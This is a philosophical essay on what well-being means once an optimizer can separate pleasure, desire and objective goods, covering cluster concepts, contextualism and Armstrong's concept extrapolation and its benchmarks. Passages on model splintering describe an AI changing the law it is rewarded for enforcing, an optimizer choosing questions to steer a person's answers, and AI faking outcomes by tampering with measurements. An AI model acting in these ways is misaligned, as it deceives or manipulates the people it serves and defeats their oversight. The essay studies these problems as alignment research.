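A desire theorist doesn't need informed people to agree with one another. If Ruth, once informed, would want a novel and her sister a garden, each is good for the person who would want it. But a list theorist who gives everyone the same list, with the same weights, can expect a match only if informed people want roughly the same things to roughly the same degree.

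Forethought doubts that fully informed desires would match a list of objective goods, even with help from advanced AI. Such AI could let each person run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting millions of years, and clear up disagreements caused by factual errors or bad reasoning. But Forethought argues that ethics also has many "free parameters", questions that facts and logic do not settle. Two people who both decided to maximize total pleasure would still have to agree on what pleasure is, which kinds of brain produce it most efficiently, and which possible experiences are best. Others would disagree about the right theory of welfare, or about how quickly the returns to each good diminish.

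The method of reflection also leaves people to decide how much weight to give their first intuitions compared with the simplicity of a theory, how to resolve contradictions in what they want, and how far from their starting point they are willing to go.

This argument is strongest if values depend on people's attitudes. If there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks, people are more likely to end up with the same beliefs. But Forethought expects the correct view to seem strange to most people, who might not act on it. Whether or not there are such facts, people might not want to act on the results of reflection. For example, someone buying a birthday present for his partner may suspect that after countless years of thought he would see no reason to favor her over a stranger, and buy the present anyway.

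*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) reprints the essay with notes in which MacAskill and his co-author, Fin Moorhouse, discuss two replies. The first is that reflection would have a common direction because everybody is drawn to pleasure and repelled by pain. They answer that people also value experiences that others find unpleasant, such as intense exercise and sad films. The second is that people would come to want those around them to get what they want too. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that people may change so much that this hope resembles a six-year-old's belief that she and a classmate will be best friends forever.

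The best reply is that people might converge for reasons other than their starting points. The arguments for one view might be much better, or a good experience might incline whoever has it to believe that it is good. Forethought takes this seriously, and thinks broad convergence, including aliens and AI systems, is more likely than convergence only among humans. It recommends acting mainly as if broad convergence were true. The main reason is that people could do more good in that case, which isn't evidence that convergence will happen.

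On the argument against convergence, agreement would also have to be very precise, because Forethought thinks that only a narrow range of futures captures most of the achievable value. It compares relying on shared human preferences to expecting two people to pick the same needle out of an enormous haystack. Informed people choosing among ordinary lives need only agree that friendship, knowledge and achievement matter and roughly how much, and the tendencies that Mill and Rawls described make this fairly plausible. An optimizer that can design new minds also needs answers to more detailed questions, and if value is fragile, small differences in those answers could lose a great deal of value.

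## Well-being as a cluster concept and the lives it leaves undecided

People who reflect for long enough can converge on the right ranking of lives only if there is one. Several writers suspect that some pairs of extreme lives have no right ranking, because the concept of well-being is too loose to settle which life is better.

### Strong people and healthy people

Alexander's Slate Star Codex essay uses "strong" as an example. A strong person usually has a firm grip and powerful arms, legs and torso, but can lack any one of these. Philosophers call this a cluster concept, meaning one that applies because of several features that usually occur together, none of them required. Because the features correlate so well, we can say that Mike Tyson is stronger than an eighty-year-old woman without comparing each feature separately. But if we compared Tyson with another very strong man who had a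 better grip and weaker arms, we could measure every muscle in both men and still not know which of them to call stronger, because the meaning of "strong" includes no rule for weighing grip against arms.

Why the features occur together also matters. In *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988), the philosopher Richard Boyd argued that many scientific categories are clusters of features held together by causes. Either some of the features help produce the others, or an underlying mechanism maintains them all. He called these homeostatic property clusters, after the processes that keep a body's temperature steady. His examples include health and biological species. Someone who sleeps well has more energy for exercise, and exercise improves sleep. Members of a species resemble one another partly because they interbreed, and while one species is splitting into two, some populations belong clearly to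 neither.

Boyd thought that research, as well as reflection on a word's meaning, can show which features belong in a cluster. Medical research can therefore settle some doubtful cases of health, sometimes in surprising ways. But he also thought that some cases would remain doubtful even if we knew all the relevant facts and true theories.

Boyd applied this to moral goodness, which he took to be a cluster of things that satisfy human needs, such as friendship, control over one's own life, and artistic expression. In moderation these goods support one another, much as economy, performance and comfort can go together in a well-designed car. Moral theories give the goods different weights, but they agree about nearly all real cases because the goods are so closely linked in real life. Those links are missing in the contrived cases that philosophers invent, and Boyd thought the questions these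 cases raise often have no right answer, even though the theories give conflicting ones. His cluster describes goods across a whole society, but he added in a note that he was inclined to think individual well-being has the same structure.

### Bishop's network theory

Bishop (2012), in *The Network Theory of Well-Being*, developed this into a theory of how well a person's life goes. His example is Felicity, who has a happy relationship, close friends, a job she is good at and a regular game of racquetball. Most people would mention all of these if asked why her life is going well, so a theorist has to explain what unites them. Bishop argues that they are linked by cause and effect. Felicity's optimism helps her succeed at work, and success makes her more optimistic. Her friends make her more trusting, which makes her a better friend.

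He calls such a web of feelings, attitudes, traits and successful dealings with the world a positive causal network. It is positive if relatively many of its parts feel good, lead to things that feel good, or are things that the person or her culture values. It is stronger if it could last longer and survive a wider range of circumstances. A person's well-being depends on the strength of her networks and of any fragments, which are things that could form part of a network for someone like her. A miserable man who enjoys a silent film has a fragment, which makes him better off.

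Experiments support some of the links. People whom psychologists put in a good mood are more likely to start a conversation with a stranger and rate job candidates more highly in simulated interviews. Bishop admits that reasonable people can dispute any single link, but thinks there is enough evidence that something like these networks exists.

If Bishop is right, hedonism and desire theory are both approximately true of ordinary lives, because strong networks contain a lot of pleasure and sensible people mostly want the things that strengthen their networks. The theories have different implications for someone like Rawls's grass counter, whose satisfied desire might bring him only discomfort and ridicule. Bishop says that would make him worse off.

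The theory is harder to apply to Ruth's possible lives. An optimizer could build her a tiny network in which seeing the lamp lit delights her and her delight keeps her tending it. With enough protection, this network could outlast any friendship. Bishop says that larger networks are usually stronger, but this small one would be very strong by his definition. Steady euphoria in the tank is also hard to classify, because the machine would maintain her feelings even if they supported nothing else. Bishop accepts that in some borderline cases there is no fact about whether someone has a positive causal network.

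### One word in several contexts

In *Is there a single concept of well-being?*, the philosopher Anna Alexandrova questions whether "well-being" has one meaning even in ordinary life. Her interest began with a dispute between psychologists who recorded people's experiences and psychologists who asked people to judge their lives as a whole. The two methods gave different results even for how painful colonoscopies were overall. She came to think the two sides were studying different phenomena.

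Alexandrova's main example, as quoted by Fletcher (2019) in *Against contextualism about prudential discourse*, is Masha, who is heavily pregnant and falls on the ice. A passer-by who asks how she is doing wants to know whether she is in pain and can get home. A close friend who asks the same question wants to know whether she is depressed and whether her hopes are being fulfilled. A social worker wants to know whether a new mother has money and people to rely on. Masha can be doing well by the first and third standards and badly by the second. Alexandrova concludes that the meaning of "well-being" varies with the context, a view called contextualism. On this view, an economist and a doctor may mean different things by the term.

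Fletcher agrees that context changes how high someone's well-being must be for her to count as "doing well", just as it changes how tall someone must be to count as "tall". An accident victim can be doing really well for someone who was recently in an accident. But he denies that context changes what well-being consists in. The social worker is checking for things that usually lead to a good life, and if pressed, she would presumably not claim that money and helpful relatives are all there is to one.

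If Fletcher is right, changing the context can change whether a life counts as good but never which of two lives is better. Similarly, a jockey who is five foot nine is tall for a jockey and short for a basketball player, but he is always taller than a man who is five foot six. Alexandrova's view, by contrast, implies that changing the context could reverse the order of two lives. There might then be no definite answer about which of two extreme lives is better until someone specified a context, and no existing context was made for comparing a life of euphoria in a tank with a life of joyless genius.

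### Two people who learn "happiness" from the same lives

Alexander describes how people could acquire slightly different concepts of happiness without noticing. A child sees a millionaire with a loving family, and her father says the man must be very happy. She sees a prisoner in chronic pain, and her mother says he must be very sad. After enough examples she has learned the word "happiness", but none showed whether it refers to positive emotion or to a favorable judgment of one's life, because the millionaire has both and the prisoner has neither.

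Suppose two people, whom Alexander calls Mr. Red and Ms. Green, learn the concept of happiness from the same examples. By chance, Mr. Red's concept leans towards life evaluation and Ms. Green's towards positive emotion. Both say that Costa Rica is happier than North Korea. But in a set of imaginary scores, Mr. Red gives Finland 5 and Costa Rica 4, while Ms. Green gives Costa Rica 5 and Finland 4.5. If they agree on 99.9 percent of questions, they may never discover that their concepts differ. At the extremes, where Alexander's train lines diverge, they would disagree constantly.

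Readers of the essay discussed whether they could use statistics to choose between the two concepts. One suggested principal component analysis, which combines several measurements into the single score that captures the most variation. Another replied that this summarizes the data without showing which measurement matters more. A hedonist would ignore the combined score and look only at positive emotion. The same reply applies to the single dimension that Margolis and colleagues found behind their five questionnaires. Averaging the two concepts wouldn't help either, because it assumes that positive emotion and life evaluation matter equally, which is part of what Mr. Red and Ms. Green disagree about.

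### The argument that some lives have no ranking

If neither learner has made a mistake, there may be no fact about which of them is right. The argument can be set out as follows:

1. People's use of "well-being" fixes what it means.
2. They have used it almost entirely for lives in which pleasure, satisfied desires and objective goods go together.
3. Several ways of weighting those goods fit that use equally well.
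4. Where those weightings rank two lives differently, nothing else favors one weighting over the others.
5. So no fact settles which of those two lives is better for the person who lives it.

The second step is somewhat exaggerated. People have long talked about unhappy geniuses and contented fools, and Freud's refusal of painkillers was a real choice between clear thought and comfort. Such cases rule out some weightings, but only where people agree about them. Bishop points out that even philosophers who specialize in well-being disagree about the experience machine and about whether a posthumous reputation can benefit anyone. It is also unclear how far anyone's judgments about such strange cases deserve trust.

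Each of the three weightings in the table below gives half the weight to one good and a quarter to each of the other two. All the numbers are invented.

| Life | Pleasure | Desires | Objective goods | Pleasure counts half | Desires count half | Objective goods count half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | 80 | 76 | 84 | 80 | 79 | 81 |
| Euphoric | 100 | 28 | 8 | 59 | 41 | 36 |
| Joyless genius | 8 | 40 | 100 | 39 | 47 | 62 |
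| Miserable | 8 | 16 | 12 | 11 | 13 | 12 |

All three weightings put the flourishing life first and the miserable one last. The euphoric life is better than the genius's if pleasure counts half, and worse under the other two weightings. If all three are permissible, meaning that ordinary use rules none of them out, then the flourishing life is definitely better than the rest, but it is indeterminate whether the euphoric life is better than the genius's.

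Many comparisons still have definite answers despite this kind of indeterminacy, even between strange lives. If a doctor cured the genius's migraines and raised her pleasure from 8 to 20, her life would improve on every weighting. But when pleasure counts for half, her life would still score only 45, against 59 for the euphoric life, so a definite improvement need not settle a comparison that was indeterminate before.

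The results also depend on whether weighted averages are the only permissible formulas. Suppose pleasure has no upper limit, and an optimizer raises the euphoric life's pleasure from 100 to 1,000. That life now scores above 260 on every weighting, far more than the flourishing life. Multiplying the three scores also ranks the flourishing life first and the miserable one last before the enhancement, but it still favors the flourishing life afterward, by about 511,000 to 224,000. If the euphoria destroyed the last of her friendships and knowledge, so that objective goods fell to zero, the product would be zero however much pleasure she felt. Ordinary lives provide little evidence for choosing between adding and multiplying, because both methods rank balanced lives in much the same order.

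### Ignorance, pluralism and rough equality

In practice, indeterminacy is hard to distinguish from ignorance. Nobody knows whether Cleopatra had more pleasant days than unpleasant ones, but presumably there was an answer, and a complete diary would reveal it. By contrast, Mr. Red and Ms. Green could both read complete diaries from Finland and Costa Rica and still disagree. Boyd warned that many moral questions are difficult only because the subject is complicated and class interests distort people's views, so a long disagreement is weak evidence that there is no answer.

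Pluralism about well-being usually means the view that several things are good for people in themselves. A pluralist could give these goods exact weights, such as half for pleasure and a quarter for friendship, and so have an answer about every pair of lives. A hedonist, who recognizes only pleasure as good in itself, may still be unable to say whether a warm bath contains more of it than a finished crossword. In *Well-Being and Pluralism*, Mitchell and Alexandrova (2020) instead use the word for a stance that welcomes diverse concepts of well-being in research. A scientist can take that stance while using a precise definition in each study.

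Two lives may also be roughly equal, as when someone chooses between similar careers and neither choice would be a serious mistake. The euphoric life and the genius's life aren't close in that way. The euphoric life is 20 points ahead when pleasure counts for half and 26 behind when objective goods count for half. Tossing a coin would be reasonable between roughly equal careers, but here it could lead to a serious loss on one permissible weighting.

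### Whether the word refers to something real

A realist can reject the first step of the argument. We learned the word "water" from rivers and rain, but it also applies to ice on a distant moon, because the word refers to a substance and the ice is made of the same molecules. On Boyd's theory of reference, a word refers to a real kind if causal processes tend, over time, to make what people say using the word approximately true of that kind. People can be badly wrong about a kind and still refer to it, as Newton's followers referred to mass even though they misunderstood space and time.

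Bishop likewise treats well-being as a real condition that scientists can investigate and that common sense describes imperfectly. If he is right, research might establish whether the tank contains well-being, whatever Mr. Red and Ms. Green think. Alexander similarly grants that his problem arises only for subjectivists like himself, who think morality depends on our conception of it, and that an ethical naturalist can simply do what is actually ethical.

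He probably concedes too much, because Boyd is an ethical naturalist and expects some contrived cases to have no answer. If well-being is a cluster held together by causes, a life in which those causes no longer operate may be a borderline case of a real kind, like a population halfway between two species. So the conclusion could be true even if the first step is false. To avoid that conclusion, a realist needs a kind with sharp boundaries, like water, and neither Boyd nor Bishop offers one for well-being.

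Well-being may also not be a single kind. *Mental Disorders as Homeostatic Property Clusters* (Fried, 2026) notes that biologists confirmed mammals as a coherent evolutionary group but not fish, since lungfish are more closely related to cows than to many other fish. Boyd considered whether human goods might similarly support one another in two or more stable arrangements, each neglecting some good that another provides, with no way to combine the best of both. Many moral disputes would then come from people's attachment to different arrangements, and we would have to distinguish two meanings of "good".

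Philosophers have also attacked the causal theory of reference. *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* replies to an objection that Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons raise against nearly every naturalist form of moral realism. They imagine a planet much like ours where a different property regulates people's use of "good". On the causal theory, its inhabitants mean something else by the word, so we don't disagree with them even when we argue about what is good. But it seems that we do. The same worry applies if one society learned "well-being" from lives rich in pleasure and another from lives rich in achievement.

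A bolder realist could say that one exact weighting is correct and we just don't know it, so that what looks like indeterminacy is really ignorance. But she would have to explain why the word "well-being" refers to that weighting rather than to a slightly different one that fits everything people have ever said about well-being equally well.

### Sharpening the concept by decision

People often make a vague word precise because they need to. The law needs a definition of adulthood, for example, and eighteen is a reasonable cutoff even though no one matures overnight on that birthday. A designer could similarly decide that pleasure counts for half, which would settle every comparison in the table.

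Boyd thought that such decisions were legitimate for limited purposes but didn't reveal anything new about the kind. If researchers comparing medical treatments had to say which of two patients was healthier, and medical theory gave no answer, he thought they should draw the line in whatever way avoided favoring one treatment. For most borderline cases he preferred a detailed description of how the case resembles typical members of the kind and how it differs. Applied to the euphoric life, that would mean reporting that the person feels wonderful, has few friends and has lost interest in most of what she wanted, without adding a verdict. An optimizer needs a score, though, and could not use the description until somebody had turned it into a number. (Methods of extending a concept to new cases try to do this in a way its users would endorse.)

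A decision about what a word means also has less authority over "well-being" than over "adulthood". A lawyer who asks why adulthood begins at eighteen and not nineteen can accept that any nearby age would have worked. But Ruth can't be expected to accept the tank just because a committee decided that "well-being" would mean pleasure, since the new definition doesn't change her reasons for wanting a real sister.

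So it matters who decides. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Philosophy of Well-Being*, Alexandrova says a responsible definition should be "fit for purpose". That standard works well when a hospital wants to compare treatments for diabetes. It gives less guidance when the purpose is to produce the best possible lives, because people disagree about what that involves. In 3:16 AM's *On the Science of Wellbeing*, she also objects to an "undemocratic and simplistic 'social planner' ideology" in the science of well-being.

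Each person could instead choose the weighting for her own life. This avoids imposing one person's concept on another, and two people could choose differently without either being mistaken. But an optimizer that can change Ruth's desires can also change which weighting she would choose, so she would have to choose before it started. Even then, she might give achievement half the weight at forty-five and, tired of work at seventy, wish she had chosen pleasure.

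## Model splintering and the extension of human happiness to new cases

If Ruth chose a weighting at forty-five, she would be choosing before anyone had seen the lives it would rank. She could instead leave her concept of happiness unfinished and extend it as new kinds of life appeared. Stuart Armstrong, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and then at Aligned AI, has developed this idea in posts since 2020. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer he co-wrote, defines concept extrapolation as the ability to take a concept, feature or goal from one context and extend it safely to a more general one. The primer proposes this as a remedy for model splintering, in which a concept breaks down because the features it relied on no longer go together.

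### What happens when a model splinters

Armstrong describes a model as a set of features, a set of environments where it works, and probabilities that link the features. The ideal gas law, for example, has four features (pressure, volume, temperature and amount of gas) and works at ordinary pressures. At 27°C, a mole of nitrogen or of carbon dioxide in a 24-litre vessel has a pressure of just over 1 bar, as the law predicts. In a half-litre vessel, the law predicts 50 bar for both, while van der Waals's more accurate equation gives 49 for nitrogen and 40 for carbon dioxide. A model for high pressures therefore needs a fifth feature, the kind of gas.

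A better model can leave the old concepts unchanged. For example, "pressure" means the same in both gas laws. A concept splinters when the new model offers several natural ways to extend it that agree about the old cases but disagree about some new ones. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, uses "mass" as an example. Special relativity distinguishes the mass a body has at rest from a quantity that grows with its speed. Someone who had learned the word "mass" from slow objects could apply it to either, because the two are practically equal for anything she had weighed.

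Armstrong's slides *“Generalised” models* give a moral example, a Croatian in the 1980s who is both a communist and a Yugoslav nationalist. While Yugoslavia lasted, he could mostly act on all his loyalties at once. By the end of 1991, the country's ruling communist party had collapsed and Croatia had declared independence, and his earlier convictions didn't determine which loyalty came first.

Features that normally occur together can separate because someone learns more about the world or because someone changes it. In the post *Reward splintering for AI design*, Armstrong imagines an AI that gets a reward for enforcing the law. Nothing the AI does in training affects the law, so the AI has no reason to distinguish the law's content from its enforcement. Once it is powerful enough to influence the law, it could make enforcement easy by changing what the law requires. Armstrong wants extra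 caution in such cases. Well-being is such a case, since the optimizer's own technology would separate pleasure from the other goods.

Learning more can also repair a splintered concept. Suppose an AI works as both a police officer and a social worker, and finds that enforcing the law sometimes makes people unhappy. It might notice that its programmers approved of both aims, and use their approval to decide between them.

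### Happiness as a bundle of features

Armstrong treats "happiness" as a label for a bundle of correlated features. Happy people smile, say they are happy and have certain chemicals in their brains. They are also biological beings with continuous memories, though people usually leave this unstated. Some of these features already occur without the others. People with paralysed faces, for example, can't smile but can certainly be happy. Armstrong is less sure about people who can't form new memories, or a simple program that prints "I am happy" forever. He is inclined to apply the label to the people but not the program, though he calls this a judgement call.

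The table follows four features of Ruth's life, first in ordinary years and then with invented technologies.

| Ruth's situation | Smiles | Feels good | Approves of her life | Succeeds at her projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good ordinary year | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A bad ordinary year | No | No | No | No |
| A mood implant, and she drops the novel | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A drug that blunts feeling, and she finishes the novel | No | No | Yes | Yes |
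| A pill that makes any life seem satisfactory | No | No | Yes | No |

Any one of the four features could be what "happy" means, because the ordinary years give us no way to distinguish them, as with Mr. Red's and Ms. Green's concepts. "All four" and "at least two of the four" also fit. Four yes-or-no features have 16 possible combinations, and only two of them occur in the ordinary years. Each of the other 14 could count as happy or not, so $2^{14}$, or 16,384, definitions fit everything so far.

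Most of those definitions are absurd lists of exceptions. To discount them, Armstrong gives each candidate $r$ a weight

$$f(r) = e^{-d(r,R)-c(r)},$$

where $d(r,R)$ is how far $r$ departs from the verdicts $R$ that people have already given, and $c(r)$ is how complicated it is. This weighting removes the absurd definitions but does little to choose among the four single features, which fit equally well and are about equally simple.

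Armstrong also suggests asking why people value happiness. They value it as an inner state, so if smiles and the feeling no longer occur together, the feeling is what matters. This works for smiles because hedonists and desire theorists would agree. It doesn't help with the mood implant, since they give different reasons for valuing Ruth's good years. Armstrong would then turn to people's preferences about how to extend their values, such as a preference for consistency, simplicity or respect for the individual. If several extensions remain, he would accept a conservative mixture of them.

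He also warns that describing happiness is different from valuing it. A psychologist who decides that people who form no new memories lack "true happiness" has only changed how she uses the term. An optimizer with the same definition as its target could sacrifice those people's happiness for anything else it is pursuing.

### Finding the possible meanings and asking about them

The technical version of concept extrapolation starts by finding several hypotheses that agree on the labelled examples. A system then has to notice when they lead to different actions. Armstrong proposes the measure

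$$\sum_r f(r)\,m(r) - m\Big(\sum_r f(r)\,r\Big),$$

where $m$ is the highest expected score available to an optimizer that pursues a given target. The left-hand term is what it could achieve by pursuing each candidate separately, and the right-hand term is the best it could do for the weighted mixture.

Suppose the candidates are good feeling and approval of one's life, each with weight ½, and the best life available to Ruth scores 7 on both. The measure is then 0. (Armstrong describes it as always positive, but it is zero whenever one life is best for every candidate.) Suppose two more lives become available, one scoring 10 for feeling and 2 for approval, the other 2 for feeling and 10 for approval. Each candidate can now reach 10 separately, but the mixture still reaches only 7, because the new lives average 6. The measure rises to 3. If the new lives had scored 10 and 9, and 9 and 10,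 it would have been only 0.5, because either life would have been nearly the best for both candidates.

Once the measure passes some threshold, Armstrong would have the system act cautiously or ask people a question that distinguishes between the leading candidates. The answers would become new labelled examples.

The goal that best fits an AI's examples may not be the one we intended. Armstrong imagines showing an AI videos of happy people to explain that we want a world with happy people in it. The AI might conclude that it should make people happy or that it should make more such videos, and the second goal fits the examples better. He thinks it would be safer for the AI to pursue both goals. That depends on the AI giving the first goal enough weight to keep it despite its worse fit.

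Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, turned the general idea into a working method called DivDis. In their example, every cow in a set of photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. A program trained on these photographs could learn to recognize either the animals or the backgrounds, and one labelled photograph of a cow in the desert would show which it should use. Similarly, many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show the drain used to treat it, so a program can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung.

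DivDis trains one neural network with several output layers (heads). Every head must predict the labelled examples correctly. On unlabelled examples from the new setting, training also pushes the heads' predictions towards statistical independence. Rewarding disagreement alone wouldn't be enough, because a head could learn to predict the opposite of another head while relying on the same feature. People then label a few of the examples on which the heads differ most, and the method keeps the most accurate head.

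For one test, Lee and colleagues removed every training photograph that showed a water bird against a land background or a land bird against water. DivDis classified 82.4 percent of photographs correctly in its worst combination of bird and background, compared with 34.8 percent for an ordinary ensemble of programs. With four labelled photographs from the new setting, it beat two other methods that used 128.

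Words can sometimes replace many labels. *Masked IRL* (2025) describes a method for learning goals from demonstrations and instructions. The method uses a language model to infer which features an instruction makes relevant, and uses the demonstrations to clarify vague instructions. If Ruth said that the feeling mattered and the smile didn't, such a system could ignore smiles from then on.

### The happy-faces test and its successors

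*Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* describes HappyFaces, a benchmark that Armstrong's company built from photographs of faces with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written across them. In the labelled photographs, smiling faces always have "HAPPY" on them and unsmiling faces always have "SAD". The unlabelled photographs include all four combinations. The program must produce two classifiers, one for the expression and one for the text, without knowing which unlabelled photographs are mismatched.

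The difficulty depends on the mix rate, the share of unlabelled photographs in which face and text conflict. A score of 75 percent means little, since two identical classifiers that read the text perfectly would average that much. The company's method scored 92.5 percent at a mix rate of 10 percent, and averaged 90.3 percent over rates from 0 to 30 percent. DivDis tends to work best at mix rates near 50 percent, where face and text are independent.

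One reader objected that this looks more like the familiar problem of sorting pictures into groups than like extending a concept. Another asked how to stop people from cropping the photographs to separate the faces from the words, and the answer was to ask them not to. The company replied that it intended HappyFaces as a toy model for monitoring systems already in use, where engineers would also use their knowledge of the subject.

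The benchmark also looks for only two of the four classifiers that fit its labelled photographs, one that reads the face and one that reads the text. The other two require both a smile and the word "HAPPY", or either one. Suppose a user wants both, and the program asks her about a smiling face with "SAD" on it. She answers "sad". A program that considers only the first two classifiers will conclude that she wants it to read the text, and will then wrongly label an unsmiling face with "HAPPY" on it as happy. A second question would catch the error, but the program won't ask one because only one of its two classifiers fits her answer.

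Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) published the fuller method, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. ACE finds the unlabelled inputs on which the classifiers already disagree most and trains the classifiers to disagree more confidently on those inputs only. The user sets a minimum share of inputs on which the concepts must differ. Averaged over six datasets, ACE gave the best results of any method with a minimum of 10 percent when the true share was 10 percent, and with a minimum of 50 percent when the true share was 50 percent or more. With the minimum at 50 percent, it did poorly when the true share was lower.

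In a version of the bird test that kept a few mismatched training photographs, ACE with the 50 percent minimum identified the bird correctly in 92.8 percent of cases and the background in 90.7 percent. DivDis scored 91.0 and 72.9 percent, and ordinary training 84.7 and 63.1 percent. Measuring only bird accuracy would have missed most of ACE's advantage, which was in identifying the background, a concept nobody had labelled.

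Daniels and colleagues also tested whether ACE could tell genuinely good outcomes from ones an AI had faked by tampering with the measurements. This resembles telling Ruth's real novel from the one in the tank. On two datasets, using small language models, ACE beat the benchmark's standard baselines but not a specialized method that looks for signs of tampering.

ACE and DivDis both need unlabelled examples from the new setting, and nobody has these for well-being because the lives in question won't exist until an optimizer produces them. The company says it eventually aims for a method that works from a single new image or even a hypothetical one, which is closer to what a welfare target would need. ACE also assumes that human concepts have natural gaps between them, with few examples on the boundary. That seems reasonable for smiling and unsmiling faces, but a technology that could set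 Ruth's mood at any level between contentment and euphoria might leave no gaps.

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, a 2024 conference paper on such methods, found that the best learning algorithm depended on the unlabelled data, and that using the second-best algorithm could lower accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. Adding more hypotheses did not solve the problem.

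Language models learn "happiness" from text that never settles what it means. In *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026) trained models on text with two kinds of invented words. Some had two separate meanings, like "bank", and others covered several narrower meanings, like "animal". The models' internal representations distinguished the separate meanings in context but left the broad words broad. If "happiness" is more like "animal", training might leave open which narrower meaning a language model extends to new cases. Keeping several readings available also uses more of a model's resources. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) argues that text with several plausible continuations takes more capacity to store and more training to fit.

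A model could also understand a concept perfectly and not pursue it. *Here's two different ways an AI can turn out unfriendly* illustrates this with evolution. Behavior that spread our ancestors' genes stopped doing so in modern conditions, but our ancestors had never represented that goal, so they can't have extended it badly. The post grants that GPT-4 could already explain why drugging isolated people with opioids isn't what "make people happy" means. Concept extrapolation helps only if the system's choices depend on the concept it has extended.

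### When the person asked has no answer

Asking a human works well for cows and camels because people know what a cow is. Ruth, however, may have no settled view about the mood implant. If her concept of happiness doesn't determine the answer, she could as easily have given the opposite one. Detecting that hypotheses disagree is useful in both cases, but a human's answer corrects the machine's mistake only in the first.

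Asking more people may reveal the difference without removing it. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) trained groups of classifiers on examples that annotators disagreed about, sometimes to preserve the disagreement and sometimes to suppress it. Which worked better depended on the structure of the disagreement. If half the annotators call the euphoric life happy because they are hedonists, a majority vote would produce a label without resolving their disagreement with the other half about what happiness is.

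Even when people know which extension they want, training a system to adopt it can limit its capabilities. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025) compared seven ways of using a small amount of alignment data to prevent bad generalization, and found a consistent trade-off between capabilities and alignment.

The questions can also change the concept. An optimizer could ask Ruth whether she would like never to feel low again, or whether she would like to stop caring about her novel. Both questions describe the mood implant, but she would probably say yes to the first and no to the second. If the optimizer can predict her answers, it is choosing its own target when it chooses the question, and getting her to approve it.

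Armstrong's remedy is to have people label some questions as manipulative, so that the AI prefers questions unlike those. But the AI must also ask people about borderline questions, and it could steer those answers too. He accepts that a sufficiently knowledgeable AI could eventually get any answer it liked while asking only questions that counted as honest. At that point people could teach it nothing more, and it would have to complete the concept by its own judgement, with extra caution. So people have to give any guidance about the strangest lives while the AI still can't predict their answers.

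### How people extended "number" and "person"

An introduction to Armstrong's posts, also called *Concept Extrapolation*, credits humans with a certain amount of this skill. "Number" is probably the best example. People first used numbers for counting and later extended them to debts and temperatures below zero. Multiplying two negatives has no obvious meaning in terms of counting sheep, but mathematicians wanted to keep the ordinary laws of arithmetic, and those laws leave only one possibility:

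$$0 = (-1)\times\big(1 + (-1)\big) = -1 + (-1)\times(-1),$$

so $(-1)\times(-1)$ must be 1.

Infinite collections were harder. With a finite collection, removing something always leaves fewer things, and two collections have the same number exactly when their members pair off. Galileo noticed that every whole number pairs off with its square (1 with 1, 2 with 4, 3 with 9), although most whole numbers are not squares. The two principles now gave different answers, so the concept of "as many" had splintered. Georg Cantor kept the pairing principle and gave up the other, so by his definition there are as many squares as whole numbers. To measure how thinly the squares are spread, mathematicians use a separate concept, density, by which the squares make up a vanishing share of the whole numbers.

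These extensions succeeded partly because they left every old answer unchanged and anyone could check that they were consistent. Perhaps more importantly, mathematicians could keep both concepts and use whichever suited the problem. We could likewise give Ruth's good feeling and her approval of her life separate names, but an optimizer would still have to decide which to increase when it couldn't increase both.

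The law extended only some of the rights of a "person" to companies, which can own property and sue but generally can't vote or marry. The moral extension of the concept to people whom earlier societies had enslaved or otherwise excluded had a different justification. Those people felt pain, made plans and loved their families, like everyone who already counted, and many argued publicly for their own inclusion. They had all the features that mattered, and societies had refused to apply the concept consistently. That makes the extension easy to defend, but a poor precedent for deciding whether a life is happy when it has the feelings of happiness and lacks what usually accompanies them.

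Honour is a closer parallel to happiness. Armstrong asks what would have happened if Homer had programmed an AI to increase people's honour. The concept has since splintered into reputation, personal integrity, chastity, readiness for revenge and more. Many people today admire integrity, don't value revenge, and think this change is an improvement, but they grew up with the later concept. Homer's warriors might have thought the part worth keeping had been lost. If everyone wore a mood implant for a century, people would probably be just as satisfied that "happiness" had always meant feeling good. Their approval would be weak evidence that this was the right way to extend the concept, because the implants would have helped to produce that approval.

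## How far intuitions about strange lives count as evidence

People who had worn mood implants for a century would be poor judges of them, and we may be too, because none of us has worn one.

A hedonist and a desire theorist would disagree about Ruth's life in the tank, and we can work this out from their theories without relying on intuitions (judgments that seem right before one has any argument for them). But anyone who says that the tank would be a disaster for her is relying on an intuition about a life nobody has lived. An objective-list theorist also relies on one when deciding how much pleasure would make up for losing every friend.

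Philosophers also use such intuitions to refute theories. They reject hedonism because of the tank, simple desire theories because of Parfit's addictive drug, and some objective-list theories because of the joyless genius. If the intuitions are worthless as evidence, the theories still diverge under extreme optimization, but we lose much of our reason to prefer one theory to another or to think that any of the extreme lives is bad.

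### Why intuitions may fail outside ordinary life

The case for distrust has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People learned to judge how well a life is going from ordinary lives.
2. Strange lives lack the cues that make those judgments reliable.
3. People who think about a strange life often fail to keep to its description or to imagine its scale.
4. So their verdicts on strange lives carry little weight.

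R. M. Hare defended something like the first two premises in *Moral Thinking* (1981). As a utilitarian, he thought people should do whatever best satisfies everyone's preferences overall, and critics kept raising cases where this required something appalling. Hare replied that our moral intuitions come from an upbringing that prepares us for situations we are likely to meet, so we have no reason to expect them to be right about fantastic ones. The same could be true of our intuitions about well-being. We learn to worry about a friend who lies in bed all day smiling at nothing, which is useful because the friend is probably ill or on drugs, but we may worry about Ruth in the tank only out of habit.

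Edouard Machery explains in *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017) why philosophers' cases are especially likely to mislead. They are unusual and often separate features that go together in everyday life. They also contain vivid but irrelevant details, such as the electrodes on Ruth's head. Machery concludes that philosophers should mostly suspend judgment about such cases.

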